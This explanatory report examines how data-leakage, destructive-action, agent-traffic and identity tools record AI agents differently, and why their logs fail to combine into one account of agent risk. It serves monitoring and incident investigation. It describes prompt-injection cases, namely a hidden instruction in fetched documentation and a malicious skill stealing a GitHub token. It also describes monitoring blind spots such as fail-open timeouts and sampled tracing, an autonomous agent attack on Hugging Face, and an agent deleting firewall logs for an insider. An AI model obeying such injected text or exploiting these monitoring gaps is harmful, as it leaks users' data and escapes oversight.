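# Why separate monitoring tools fail to give one picture of AI agent risk

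## What an AI agent is and what a single picture of its risk requires

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions over several steps. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent plans, acts, checks the result and carries on until it finishes the task or needs human input. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy post by Claude developer Anthropic, gives the example of an agent that handles an employee's travel receipts. The agent transcribes each photo, categorizes the expense and submits it through the company's system. If the system flags a hotel charge as too high, the agent may ask whether to look up the expense policy before it tries again. Nobody sets the order of these steps beforehand, so finding out what the agent did requires records.

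Organisations collect such records with separate tools. Data-leakage tools look for sensitive data moving outside permitted locations, destructive-action tools look for deletions and overwrites, and agent-traffic tools inspect the messages agents exchange with each other or with their tools. Combining the results into one account of risk is hard, partly because people do not agree on what counts as one agent.

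Official definitions of an AI agent differ. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), uses "AI agent" for a whole system, which includes at least one generative model, the "scaffolding software" that gives it tools, and possibly several sub-agents that each do part of a larger task. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a system that contains one or more agents. A lead agent with four sub-agents is therefore one agent in NIST's usage and five in the directorate's, so a figure for incidents per agent would differ fivefold.

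### The parts of an agent

The model picks the next step. It produces text, and some of that text is a tool call, which is a request to run a function, a command or an outside service. The model cannot run anything itself. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) describes the model as proposing an action, while the software around it manages the credentials and controls whether the command executes.

That software is the harness. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) defines it as all the code that runs between one call to the model and the next. This code reads the model's tool calls, runs them, puts the results into the next prompt, compresses the history, and reads and writes memory. (NIST's term "scaffolding" means roughly the same thing. Anthropic uses "harness" more narrowly, for the instructions and guardrails that the model works under.) The harness has a large effect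 on how an agent performs. Earlier work cited in the paper found that coding harnesses running the same model differed by a factor of up to 40 in the tokens, or word fragments, they used per solved task, and that changing the harness could reverse the ranking of models. A log entry that names only the model therefore does very little to identify the agent. The harness is also where evidence is created or lost about a session, which is one run of an agent on one task, from the first instruction to the last action.

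Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. The application the user runs, called the host, opens a separate client for each server it connects to. A server is a program that offers tools, such as database queries, and it may run on the same machine or across the internet. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) includes the design principle that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. This is sound security practice, but it also means that a database server can log a deletion without any record of the conversation that led to it.

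Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that let the agent into other systems. Identity logs record who signed in and what they did, and show which account a credential belongs to. The agent may use the user's own account. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing that runs agent actions under the user's identity, so that a shared facility can attribute jobs to an authenticated person. The agent may instead have a service account, the kind used by other software, which *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) called the most likely arrangement in companies in the near term. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a conventional service account is used to run a stable program against predefined resources. An agent with the same kind of account chooses its tools as it works, lets untrusted material influence its next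 decision and hands out subtasks, so an investigator can infer much less about its behavior from the account name.

Finally, somebody started the agent. Delegation means handing a task, and the authority for it, from a person to an agent or from one agent to another. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which deals with security incident reporting for agents, notes that an agent may receive its task from a person or another agent. The agent that takes over the work may be a sub-agent of the same product. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, passes work to sub-agents that run in parallel, and Anthropic concedes that users then no longer have a single visible thread of actions to follow. The agent taking over may also belong to another organisation and receive the task through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that agents use to describe themselves and pass tasks to each other.

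### One agent in many places, many agents behind one account

A single coding agent on an office laptop can involve many processes and connections, as Anthropic's documentation for developers shows. The developer's application starts the Claude Code program as a separate child process. That program calls the model over the network, launches shell commands and may start sub-agents. Local MCP servers add further processes on the laptop, and remote ones add network endpoints, the addresses at which machines exchange traffic. Each connection may use a different credential, such as a key for the model vendor, a token for the code repository or a login for the database. For this one agent, a monitor on the laptop records a group of related processes, a monitor on the network records traffic to several addresses, and the database records a login.

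Different companies also hold different parts of the evidence. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) studies how to trace a harmful agent back to the account that deployed it. It observes that a single operator runs many agents at once and that one task spawns several agents, sessions and subprocesses. In the setting it describes, the vendor that hosts the AI model logs each model call against an account but cannot see what the agent then does in the world. The party the agent acts on can see actions, source accounts and traffic, but has nothing that identifies the vendor, the session or the customer.

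The documentation describes the reverse problem just as often, where several agents or users appear under one identity. The Australian Signals Directorate warns organisations against sharing keys across several agents. A remote MCP server typically serves many clients. When one deployment of Anthropic's agent software serves many end users, the identity fields in its records show the service's credential unless the developer adds the end user's identity to each request. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that anyone holding an agent's packaged software, model file or access key can replicate it indefinitely, with no cryptographic difference between the copies. Ten copies using one key therefore look like a single, very busy agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends identifiers for individual running instances, because the name of a model or a type of agent would not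 distinguish the actions of identical agents.

### Events, alerts and incidents

Security teams describe their records in terms that predate agents. An event is a single recorded occurrence, such as a sign-in, a file read or a tool call. An alert is an event or pattern that a tool flags. An incident is a case of harm or near-harm. It may produce many alerts, or none if no tool was set up to detect that kind of harm.

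A schema is an agreed set of fields and permitted values for a record. Normalisation translates records from different tools into one schema, so that a value labelled "user" in one tool and "principal" in another ends up in the same field. It does not establish whether two values in that field belong to the same agent, which is the job of record matching. Correlation groups events or alerts that belong to the same activity.

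Much of this work happens in a SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects records from many tools and searches them together. Definitions differ on whether a SIEM must also correlate those records. NIST's glossary entry, *Security Information and Event Management (SIEM) Tool*, requires only that the application gather security data and present it through a single interface. TechTarget's *What is SIEM (security information and event management)?* includes correlation in its definition. An organisation could meet NIST's definition with a screen that shows a leak alert and a deletion alert from the same agent side by side without connecting them.

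### Five questions

A coherent picture of agent risk has to answer these questions:

1. Which agents exist?
2. Which agent did what?
3. On whose authority did it act?
4. Which alerts belong to one incident?
5. How often do incidents happen per unit of use?

An inventory of agents is hard to keep current when the agents are short-lived. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping a trusted registry of agents and periodically comparing it with the agents actually running. But the companion report on agents in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that some systems create, clone and destroy short-lived agents so quickly that lasting credentials become impractical. A weekly check would miss an agent that ran for four minutes between checks. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept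 paper, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public whether the data that identify an agent should last only as long as its task or stay fixed.

Attributing actions requires more than a complete log. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes recording what a run leaves behind (instructions, tool calls, outputs, messages between agents) from modelling how those items relate. A log may hold every tool call and still not show which agent's message prompted which call. The Australian guidance gives an example in which planning, retrieval and execution agents together approve a payment or update a record, the outcome is wrong, and fragmented logs make it difficult to tell which component caused the error.

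An agent may have permission to do something that the person asking has no authority to request. In another scenario from the same guidance, a company gives a patching agent broad write access to its devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to delete the logs, even though the insider does not belong to the privileged IT group. A record of the agent's account would show a permitted action. To find out whether the requester had authority, an investigator needs the request, the requester's name and any approval.

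Existing agent logs often lack the information needed to check whether actions happened in the right order. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which researchers replayed agent logs through a monitor that checks rules about the order of events. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. Without that information, the monitor could not check a rule such as "delete only after approval" and could do little more than flag risky types of action.

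Delegation between agents makes accountability harder to assign. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) asks who is accountable if agent A asks agent B to delete a file and B does so. It recommends recording every such exchange, including the calling agent's identity, the task description, the authorisation token, the time and the outcome. Even a perfect record would leave room for dispute because, as *Beyond Predictable Paths* observes, an agent can faithfully carry out dangerous instructions from a trusted, authenticated user. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that an organisation can make a system owner or an approver accountable in advance, so that accountability does not rest entirely on finding one decisive actor afterwards. This settles who answers for the damage, but whoever has to intervene still needs to know which agent to stop.

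The 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, showed the need to group alerts. Hugging Face detected and contained an autonomous attack on its infrastructure, while OpenAI separately discovered anomalous activity in one of its own evaluations. Both had found the same incident. According to Chocron and colleagues, Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI as the vendor from the attack traffic, and the link emerged only when the two investigations connected. They consider existing methods good enough for individual incidents, but every incident requires its own slow investigation across several organisations.

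Answering the last question requires a rate, the number of incidents divided by the amount of use. Suppose tools raise 12 alerts over 1,000 sessions, all stemming from three incidents. The rate is 3 per 1,000 sessions, but an analyst who counts each alert as an incident will report 12. The amount of use is also ambiguous, because it may mean sessions, tool calls or running agents. Leaving it out is worse, because growth in use then looks like growth in risk. Gartner, a research firm whose figures Chocron and colleagues cite, estimated that under 5% of enterprise applications had task-specific agents in 2025 and projected that 40% would by the end of 2026. If use grew at a similar pace, incidents could triple while the risk per session fell.

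### An invented case

An employee asks a coding agent to tidy a customer database. The agent reads customer records, passes part of the job and some of those records to a supplier's agent, and deletes a table.

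## What data-leakage, destructive-action and agent-traffic tools count as an agent

The leak, the deletion and the message to the supplier's agent all happen in one session, but most tools that would record them count something other than sessions.

### Data-leakage tools

Companies used data-leakage tools to monitor employees before they had AI agents, and the tools still organise their records by user account. Microsoft Purview Data Loss Prevention (DLP), for example, inspects content where people store and send it. Microsoft lists Exchange email, SharePoint sites, OneDrive accounts, Teams messages, devices, on-premises repositories and the Fabric and Power BI analytics services. An administrator writes a policy, such as a ban on sending payment card numbers outside the company, and Purview checks files and messages against it.

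When activity matches a data loss prevention rule, Purview creates an event. According to a 2024 version of Microsoft's *Get started with the data loss prevention alerts*, every event records the user who took the action, the service where the match occurred, the policy and rule, and the type of sensitive information. Events on a device also record its hostname, IP address and device ID, and the file's path and hashes. A newer description from Microsoft adds the application, such as Edge or Outlook. The 2024 list has no field for an agent, a session or a task. Coding agents on a laptop run with the privileges of the person using it, so the user field would probably show the employee's name whether the employee or the agent sent the file.

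Administrators can set alerts to trigger after a single event, such as one email with ten or more customers' card numbers, or after an accumulation, such as ten emails with one card number each over 48 hours. Purview also groups matches under the same rule and in the same location, using a window of one minute on some subscriptions and 15 minutes on others. An agent that sent one customer record a minute for 15 minutes could therefore produce about 15 alerts at one company and one or two at another with an identical policy.

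Microsoft has since extended Purview to agents, largely by treating them as additional users. A company can use Agent 365, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's agents, to create an "agent instance" with its own user ID. The administrator then adds that instance to a DLP policy "as you would a user", according to Microsoft's guide, or adds a security group that contains it. This separates the agent's actions from the employee's, but a single instance may run many sessions, which would all appear under the same ID.

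According to the guide, DLP for these instances covers only exchanges between people and agents in Teams, OneDrive or SharePoint, and email. Purview's audit log covers more, including calls from agents to tools and messages between agents. If an agent instance sent customer records directly to another agent, the audit log could contain the exchange even though no DLP policy applied to it. The guide also warns that an agent instance does not detect when a policy blocks its action. It may continue as if a blocked email had been sent, so Microsoft tells the agent's owner to monitor the policy and understand the effect on later steps.

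An agent may trigger no data loss prevention (DLP) alerts simply because no policy covers it. Microsoft's *Understand how agents change your data security posture* notes that new agent instances do not inherit policies. Coverage also depends on the type of agent. Agents built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making custom agents, get DLP support, but Security Copilot agents do not. Microsoft's *Map Purview capabilities to agent types* tells administrators to look up the agent's parent application before configuring anything. Help Net Security's *Microsoft responds to security challenges facing code, AI agents, and models* reported that Purview was gaining protections against data exfiltration by coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex.

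Even a field called "AgentId" needs checking, because Microsoft's documentation defines it in two conflicting ways. The guide to Purview audit logs defines it as a unique identifier for an agent and lists a separate field, AgentVersion, for the version. But a reference page for one of Microsoft's security log tables describes AgentId as the agent's version number or version ID. This is probably a copying error, since the wording matches the audit guide's definition of AgentVersion. An analyst who relied on that page would treat every agent on the same version as one agent.

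### Destructive-action tools

Destructive-action tools record different things depending on where they run. A monitor on the operating system records a process tree, meaning a program and the programs it started. A database's audit log records the account that issued a command. Other monitors run between the model and its tools and can intercept a tool call before it runs.

Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, a security product for laptops and other devices, now combines a process tree with intercepted tool calls. Its protection for local agents was in public preview in July 2026, according to Redmond Channel Partner (2026). This protection relies on hooks, which are points in an agent's execution where another program can inspect an action and stop it. Microsoft explains that Defender checks the user's prompt, each tool call before it runs, and the tool's response. These quick checks happen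 only at those points and do not continuously monitor the agent's process. The protection supports only Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, so a different coding agent on the same laptop would not get it.

The checks look for prompt injection, or malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads. In Microsoft's example, a coding agent fetches a project's documentation, which contains a hidden instruction to read a local settings file and post its contents to an outside address. Defender detects the instruction in the tool's response and blocks the action before any data leaves.

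This works poorly for the invented case. If the agent deleted the table through bad judgement alone, there is no injection to find, so Defender might not raise an alert, although a database monitor with a rule against dropping tables would.

When Defender raises an alert, an investigator can see the affected agent and its process tree. Defender gives alerts a severity from Low to Critical in block mode but marks them all Informational in audit mode, which Microsoft recommends for the start of a rollout. A company that counted only alerts of Low severity and above would miss all of these alerts from devices still in audit mode.

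Defender's inventory treats an agent as a program on a device. Microsoft lists the agent's name, version and process, the associated device and user, and any MCP servers Defender has detected. One sample query for linking agents to people matches each agent with the users who have credentials on its device. On a shared machine, that query could return five people for one agent without showing which one started the session.

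#### What an intercepted tool call can contain

Copilot Studio offers a fuller record. Before one of its agents uses a tool, Copilot Studio can send details of the call to an outside security system, which allows or blocks it. Microsoft's specification requires the agent's ID, a conversation ID, the message that prompted the call, the tool's definition and the input values. The request may also contain the user's ID, a plan ID, the step in the plan, the parent agent and the reason for choosing the tool. In Microsoft's example, a user asks the agent to email a customer, and the draft has an unfamiliar address in the BCC field. The security system blocks the call and gives that address as the reason.

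With all these fields, an investigator could find out which agent made the call, in which conversation and at whose request. But the user's ID is optional, so a valid record might not identify the person. If the security system doesn't respond within one second, the agent runs the tool as if it had received permission. A slow monitor would therefore let a deletion through, and unless it recorded the delay, an investigator reading its log might think it had assessed the call in time.

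Security products may also use only part of the data they receive. CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector* states that the company's product analyses the tool name and inputs but not the user's prompt or the conversation history. The product therefore could not distinguish a deletion that an employee requested from an identical one that a malicious document triggered. It also does not scan the tool's output, because Copilot Studio calls the security system only before the tool runs. It can show that an agent was about to delete a table, but an investigator needs the database's log to confirm that the deletion succeeded.

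Some actions also happen before the model is involved. *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents* (Levine, Lejeail and Mooney) describes a controlled test in which researchers at the monitoring company Datadog reproduced a malicious skill, a package of instructions for Claude Code. While Claude Code was preparing the skill for the model, the skill ran a command that read the developer's GitHub token and sent it to an attacker. The model later refused to run the skill, but by then the attacker had the token. A command like this may not appear in records of the model's inputs and outputs.

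### Agent-traffic tools

An agent-traffic tool is usually a gateway through which agents send their requests. For example, agentgateway handles traffic to AI models and MCP servers. According to agentgateway's *MCP observability*, the gateway logs each MCP request with its method, target server, tool name, session ID and trace ID, but not the tool's arguments or results unless an administrator adds them. By default, the log would show that a program called a query tool on a customer database, but not whether the query read one row or deleted a table.

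The gateway can also record a user, a group and an agent session, but only when it has values for them. According to agentgateway's *View and customize logs*, it detects the session from request headers that it recognises as coming from particular agents. If a request has no such header and the administrator has not configured another way to identify the session, the log has no session field. Administrators must set up authentication before they can filter the logs by user.

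Most gateway log entries are events rather than alerts, since the gateway logs ordinary requests too. An alert needs a further rule, such as one that fires when a content filter rejects a request. The agentgateway log then shows which filter ran and what it did, but never the matched content. If a data-leakage tool flagged the same customer record, an analyst could not use the record's text to connect that flag to the gateway's log entry.

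Other gateways log different things. Google Cloud's *Monitor traffic through Agent Gateway* describes logs that record whether a request was allowed or denied, the MCP method, the tool name and the matching entry in the company's agent registry. For busy systems, Google recommends detailed tracing of only 1% or 0.1% of requests. At 1%, a single deletion has a one in a hundred chance of being traced, unless the calling agent has already marked the request for tracing and the gateway honours that mark. The ordinary request log is separate from this sampling. Tyk's gateway adds four MCP fields to its standard access log, none of which identifies an agent: the method, the type and name of the tool or resource, and an error code.

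#### MCP after the end of sessions

MCP used to supply a session ID that gateways could log. In the November 2025 version, a client first sent a server its name and version, and the server could reply with a session ID that the client had to include in every later request. Each session covered a connection between one client and one server, not an agent's run on a task, so an agent that used four servers could have four session IDs at once. Some connections had no ID because, as the Agentic AI Foundation points out, session state was optional for server developers.

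The version released on 28 July 2026 (PPC Land, 2026) removed both the introduction and the session ID to make large services easier to run. Each request now contains everything needed to process it, so any copy of a server can answer any request (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

The Model Context Protocol changelog recommends, but does not require, that clients send their name and version with every request. The name is also a weak identifier. In the announcement's example, every employee running the same release would share the name "my-app" and version "1.0".

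If a server needs to connect several calls, it can issue its own reference, such as a shopping-basket ID, which the model passes back as an argument to the next tool call. This makes gateway logs less useful for following an agent, because the value that connects the calls has moved from a header into the tool arguments, which agentgateway leaves out of its logs by default. Its documentation still lists an MCP session ID among the log fields, but the new version of the protocol no longer provides one. The new version also standardises the names of the fields that carry trace IDs. If a company's agents and servers all pass these IDs on, it can follow a request from the user's application to the tool.

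#### A2A agent cards

Agents that accept work through A2A publish an agent card, a file at a standard web address that other agents read to find out what the agent can do and where to send tasks. These cards are a reasonable basis for an inventory of available agents. However, each card describes a service rather than a particular run, so two tasks sent to the same agent on the same afternoon would involve the same card.

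A gateway can also change what the card contains. *AI A2A Proxy*, from the gateway software maker Kong, describes a plugin that replaces the agent's address in the card with the gateway's own. Clients then send their tasks through the gateway, which helps with monitoring. But an inventory built from these cards will list the gateway's address instead of the addresses of the agents behind it.

To follow individual jobs, an investigator needs the task records. Kong's *Observability and control layer for Agent-to-Agent protocol traffic* lists task IDs, method calls, message contents and errors among the data in Kong's audit logs, and context IDs among the data in its traces. The task ID comes from the receiving agent's response, according to Kong's *Gen AI OpenTelemetry spans attributes reference*. In the invented case, the task ID would therefore be the best value to give the supplier, whose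 own logs should contain it. But it does not identify the sender. Kong's A2A software works independently of authentication, which an administrator has to configure separately, according to Kong's *Route A2A agent traffic through AI Gateway*.

An inventory based on gateway traffic also misses any agent that does not use the gateway. When Datadog searched its own systems, Levine and colleagues found agents and other AI applications that sent requests straight to model providers such as OpenAI.

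### The three records from the invented case

Suppose the coding agent saves customer records to a file on the laptop and sends the file to the supplier's agent through the company's A2A gateway. A few minutes later, it deletes the table. The company has a data-leakage tool on the laptop and a destructive-action tool that receives tool calls in a format like Copilot Studio's.

The data-leakage tool records:

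- Time: 14:02:09
- User: m.osei
- Device: LT-0417
- IP address: 10.20.4.17
- File: customers_export.csv
- Match: customer account numbers

The agent-traffic tool records:

- Time: 14:02:10
- Source address: 10.20.4.17
- Destination: agents.supplier.example
- Task ID: task-9b2
- Context ID: ctx-31

The destructive-action tool records:

- Time: 14:06:40
- Agent ID: agent-77c0
- Conversation ID: conv-58
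- User ID: not supplied
- Tool: run_sql
- Input: DROP TABLE customers_old

The leak and the message to the supplier share an IP address, but the deletion has no identifier in common with either. The shared address suggests that the leak and the message came from the same laptop. They may not have come from the same agent, because another agent or the employee's browser would use that address too. If the laptop's traffic passed through a proxy on its way to the gateway, the two addresses could differ. An analyst might connect the deletion with the other two events because it happened four minutes later and also involved customer data, but that would be a guess.

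Better configuration could link all three records to the same employee. With authentication switched on, the gateway could record the employee's name, and Copilot Studio's format has a field for a user ID, although it holds an internal account ID rather than a login name. The records would still not show whether the employee was running one agent or several.

### Tools that cover more than one kind of risk

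Several products already cross these boundaries. Microsoft (2026) has added Defender's checks to the gateway in Agent 365, so the system that carries agents' tool calls can also block a harmful one before it runs. Microsoft also says the Defender portal groups data loss prevention (DLP) alerts with related alerts from devices and email into a single incident. The portal keeps incidents for six months, while Purview's own DLP dashboard keeps alerts for 30 days, so an investigator who starts two months after a leak would find the alert only in the portal.

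Trent, who writes about Microsoft security products, notes that the gateway protection applies only to tool calls made through Microsoft's Work IQ MCP service or MCP tools the customer has registered with Agent 365. Agents on laptops use the separate hook-based protection. A company could therefore have Defender everywhere and still get different records for cloud and laptop agents.

Datadog's AI Guard comes closer to treating the session as the unit. It examines prompts, tool calls and sensitive data, and connects them in a trace of the agent's run. Levine and colleagues describe an alert that fires when a prompt looks like an attempt to steal data and a tool returns credentials or certain personal information in the same session. A separate data-leakage tool could flag the personal information, but it would not have the prompt. The Datadog team says such an alert gives investigators a possible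 route for a leak, but they still need evidence that the data went somewhere unauthorised.

The identity company Okta instead uses a gateway that links each tool call to both an agent and a human user. If it works as Okta describes, its log would fill the gap in the deletion record above. But the description comes from Okta's marketing, and the product is still a research release. The gateway also can log only the calls that pass through it.

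The identifiers in these products also vary widely in how long they last. A user account may exist for years and cover thousands of sessions, while a process ends when the program exits.

| Tool | Unit counted | Identifier | How long the identifier lasts | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purview DLP (data leakage) | User account or agent instance | User name or agent user ID, plus device ID on a device | Until an administrator removes the account or device | Direct exchanges between agents; instances outside any policy |
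| Defender runtime protection (destructive actions) | Agent program on a device | Agent name, process and device | The process lasts for one run of the program; the name lasts as long as the installation | Damage without prompt injection; unsupported agents |
| Copilot Studio tool-call interface (destructive actions) | Tool call | Agent ID and conversation ID | The agent's lifetime; one conversation | Whether the action succeeded |
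| MCP gateway log (agent traffic) | Request | Session ID in older versions; client name and version in the new one | One connection; as long as anyone uses that release | Tool arguments, by default; agents that bypass the gateway |
| A2A gateway log (agent traffic) | Request or task | Task ID and context ID | One task; one series of related exchanges | The sender, unless the company adds authentication |
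| Datadog AI Guard (data leakage and actions) | Session | Trace of the session | One session | Agents without Datadog's monitoring code |
| Okta Agent Gateway (traffic and identity) | Tool call | Agent identity and user identity | Until an administrator removes them | Calls that bypass the gateway |

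## How identity systems log one agent as a user, an application or a service

The deletion record in the invented case has an agent ID but no user. An identity log could supply the name, because most company systems require an access token before they act on a request. An access token is signed data that identifies the requester, the target service and the permissions granted. An agent can obtain a token in its own name or on behalf of a user, which largely determines whose name appears in the log.

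Microsoft Entra, which manages accounts and sign-ins for organisations, has a framework for agents called Entra Agent ID. Microsoft documents it in enough detail to trace an agent from its creation to its log entries.

### How Entra represents an agent

In Microsoft Entra, a developer registers an ordinary application once, and each organisation that uses it gets a local account for it, called a service principal. Agent ID extends this arrangement to AI agents. An agent identity blueprint is a template for one kind of agent, such as a sales assistant. A blueprint principal represents the blueprint in each organisation's directory and creates agent identities there. Each agent identity is an instance of the template, and Entra treats it as a special type of service principal. Because some systems accept only user accounts, Microsoft also lets each agent identity have one user account of its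 own. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) notes that this account can have a mailbox and join Teams channels.

Only the blueprint holds credentials. It uses them to obtain tokens for all its agent identities, so the credential behind a request cannot show which identity made it. An agent identity can still be traced to its blueprint, because each identity belongs to exactly one blueprint, according to Microsoft's *Agent autonomous app OAuth flow*.

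### How an agent gets a token

When an agent acts in its own name, its software makes two requests to Entra, as Datadog Security Labs describes:

1. It sends the blueprint's credential and the ID of the agent identity it wants to use. Entra returns a token that works only for a further exchange.
2. It presents that token as its credential and asks for another one, this time as the agent identity and for a particular service, such as Microsoft Graph, the interface through which software reaches Microsoft email, files and directory data.

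An agent can act on behalf of a user only after that user signs in. A blueprint cannot start a sign-in, so it must get a user token from a separate client application, as Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* explains. This token must name the blueprint as its recipient, according to *Agent On Behalf Of Oauth Flow* (2026), a record of changes to Microsoft's documentation. The agent's software also obtains an exchange token that is valid only for the blueprint and one of its agent identities. It sends both tokens to Entra and receives a token for the service it needs to call.

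An agent that has its own user account can also act through that account. In Microsoft's *Agent's user account impersonation protocol*, the blueprint impersonates the agent identity, which then impersonates the account. The resulting token is a user token, although no person signed in.

According to Microsoft, the tokens differ in these fields:

| How the agent acts | Subject | Type of subject | Application | Agent markers |
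|---|---|---|---|---|
| In its own name | Agent identity | app | Agent identity | 11 for the actor and 11 for the subject |
| On behalf of a user | The human user | user | Agent identity | 11 for the actor |
| Through its own user account | The agent's user account | user | Agent identity | 11 for the actor and 13 for the subject |

Which of these fields are logged depends on the service that receives the token. If a database recorded only the subject and its type, an agent working for m.osei would look the same as m.osei working alone, and an agent with its own user account would look like another employee. To tell agents from people, the database would have to log the application or the markers (11 for an agent identity, 13 for an agent's user account). Microsoft also recommends logging the parent blueprint's ID when the token includes it.

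In the invented case, an on-behalf-of token would be the most useful, because a complete log entry would contain both m.osei and the agent. A token in the agent's own name would identify only the agent. Neither token would show whether m.osei asked for the deletion, since both list permissions and have no field for the task.

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about the application field of an on-behalf-of token. The page on token claims puts the agent identity in that field, but the overview of agent tokens describes the blueprint as the acting entity. If the overview were right, every instance of the sales assistant would have the same actor. An analyst should check a token from the company's own system before writing rules that depend on this field.

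In on-behalf-of tokens from Auth0, another identity provider, the user is also the subject, but the agent appears in a claim called "act", with the client application nested inside it. A company that uses both products has to map Entra's application field and Auth0's "act" claim to the same field before it can search for agents across both.

The token's subject also affects which security policies apply. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a tracker of changes to Microsoft's documentation, reports that access policies aimed at agent identities do not cover on-behalf-of traffic, because the user is the token's subject. An agent identity blocked under such a policy could therefore still act for employees.

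### What Entra's logs record

Entra's audit log, which records changes to accounts and settings, lists each agent object under the older type it builds on. Creating a blueprint appears as "Add application", creating an agent identity as "Add service principal" and creating an agent's user account as "Add user". Someone who used "Add user" events to count new employees would also count agents.

Two Microsoft pages appear to contradict each other on whether the audit log identifies agents. The FAQ states that audit logs do not distinguish agent identities from other identity types by default, but the log reference describes a property, agentType, that makes this distinction. The property appears in the fields for who initiated an action, who performed it and what it affected. Any value other than "notAgentic" means that an agent was involved.

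The FAQ is probably describing an older version of the log. An earlier copy of Microsoft's log reference lists the same event types but does not mention agentType in its section on audit logs, while the current reference lists it under schema changes. The FAQ is still correct that event names and categories are the same for agents and everything else. Analysts therefore can't distinguish agents by filtering on category, but they can find the agentType property by opening an individual event.

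A script that retrieves audit events through Microsoft Graph receives the values that mark blueprint principals and agents' user accounts only if its request includes a special header. Without the header, the script could recognise an agent identity but miss the same agent's user account.

For events without a usable marker, the FAQ suggests looking up the object ID from the audit log in Microsoft Graph, which returns the object's type. Analysts can also use the correlation ID in the sign-in logs to find out who was involved. Events that predate agentType probably still need one of these methods.

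Microsoft Entra's sign-in logs, which record requests for tokens, mark agents more clearly, with a separate sign-in type and filters for the kind of agent. But Entra divides sign-ins among four logs: interactive users, non-interactive users, service principals and managed identities (accounts that Azure maintains for its own services). Agent sign-ins may appear in any of them. Someone who searches only the service principal log could find what an agent did in its own name but miss what it did for employees.

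Existing alerts may also miss agents. Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that companies' current rules and dashboards do not recognise the new agent types. An agent identity is labelled "agenticAppInstance" in the audit log, but Microsoft's sample query for sign-ins searches for "AgentIdentity". A SIEM rule that searches for the same label in both logs would fail to connect an agent's creation with its first sign-in.

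### Joining activity records to an agent

The audit and sign-in logs do not cover everything an agent does with its token. If it reads a file or sends an email through Microsoft Graph, the Graph activity log records the request but does not mark it as an agent's. According to the FAQ, requests from an agent identity look like any application's, and requests from an agent's user account look like any user's. Microsoft tells analysts to join these records with the sign-in logs.

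Microsoft's *Investigate authentication issues using sign-in logs* gives the fields for this join. SignInActivityId in the Graph log corresponds to UniqueTokenIdentifier in the sign-in log. Suppose an unfamiliar user account has emailed a customer list to an outside address. An analyst could trace it as follows:

1. The Graph activity record shows the user ID user-e41 and the sign-in activity ID tok-6f.
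2. The sign-in record for tok-6f marks the account as an agent's user account.
3. The directory entry for user-e41 gives its parent, the agent identity agent-20d3.
4. The directory entry for agent-20d3 gives its blueprint and its sponsor, the person or group accountable for the agent.

The sponsor may have had nothing to do with the email. Microsoft intends this field to give the company someone to contact in a security incident.

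The trace fails if the company keeps Graph activity logs but not sign-in logs. It may also fail if someone has deleted the agent identity, because the directory lookup then returns less. Some Graph requests have no matching sign-in because Microsoft leaves certain sign-ins by its own applications out of the logs to spare customers the cost of storing them. An unmatched request is therefore weak evidence of a hidden agent.

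Even a successful trace shows only which agent identity and token were used, not which session. The sample token in Microsoft's documentation is valid for just over eight hours. An agent could complete dozens of tasks with such a token, and all its requests would trace back to the same sign-in. A task that ran overnight might need two tokens, and its requests would then trace back to two sign-ins.

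### Three inventories of the same company

Microsoft gives the example of a company that deploys a sales assistant for five sales teams. The company has one blueprint and five agent identities, which all appear as "Sales Assistant Agents" in the administrator's view. Suppose the same company also has six coding agents and one expenses agent:

| Kind of agent | Blueprints | Agent identities | Agents' user accounts |
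|---|---|---|---|
| Sales assistant | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Coding agent | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Expenses agent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 12 | 6 |

The company has three, 12 or six agents, depending on the column. If it had six incidents last month, the rate was two per blueprint, one for every two agent identities or one per user account. User accounts would be an especially poor basis for the rate if the coding agents caused the incidents, because none of those agents has an account.

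The columns also change at different times. If the company deletes three of the sales identities, the total falls from 12 to 9, but the number of user accounts stays at 6. The Microsoft FAQ explains that the accounts left behind can no longer sign in, but Entra does not show them as disabled or deleted. An administrator has to remove them separately.

Unused agents can inflate the count of agent identities for more than a year. The documentation tracker describes an optional preview policy that disables an identity after 90 days of inactivity and deletes it after 455. The count can also rise without anyone building a new agent. In September 2026, Microsoft began automatically moving Copilot Studio agents without an Entra agent identity into Agent ID. A company tracking its agent identities that autumn could have mistaken the migration for rapid adoption.

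One column cannot be estimated from another. Datadog Security Labs gives a limit of 250 agent identities per blueprint in each organisation, but according to the FAQ this applies only to third-party platforms that create identities without a signed-in user. Copilot Studio has no such limit.

Agent identities are the best starting point for an inventory, because each one is a deployment that an administrator can inspect and disable. Blueprints matter more when a credential leaks, since anyone with a blueprint's credential can act as all its agents. Neither is a good measure of use. Microsoft's log reference calls an agent identity "a specific running instance", but the one in the sales example is a standing deployment that could serve a whole team through thousands of sessions.

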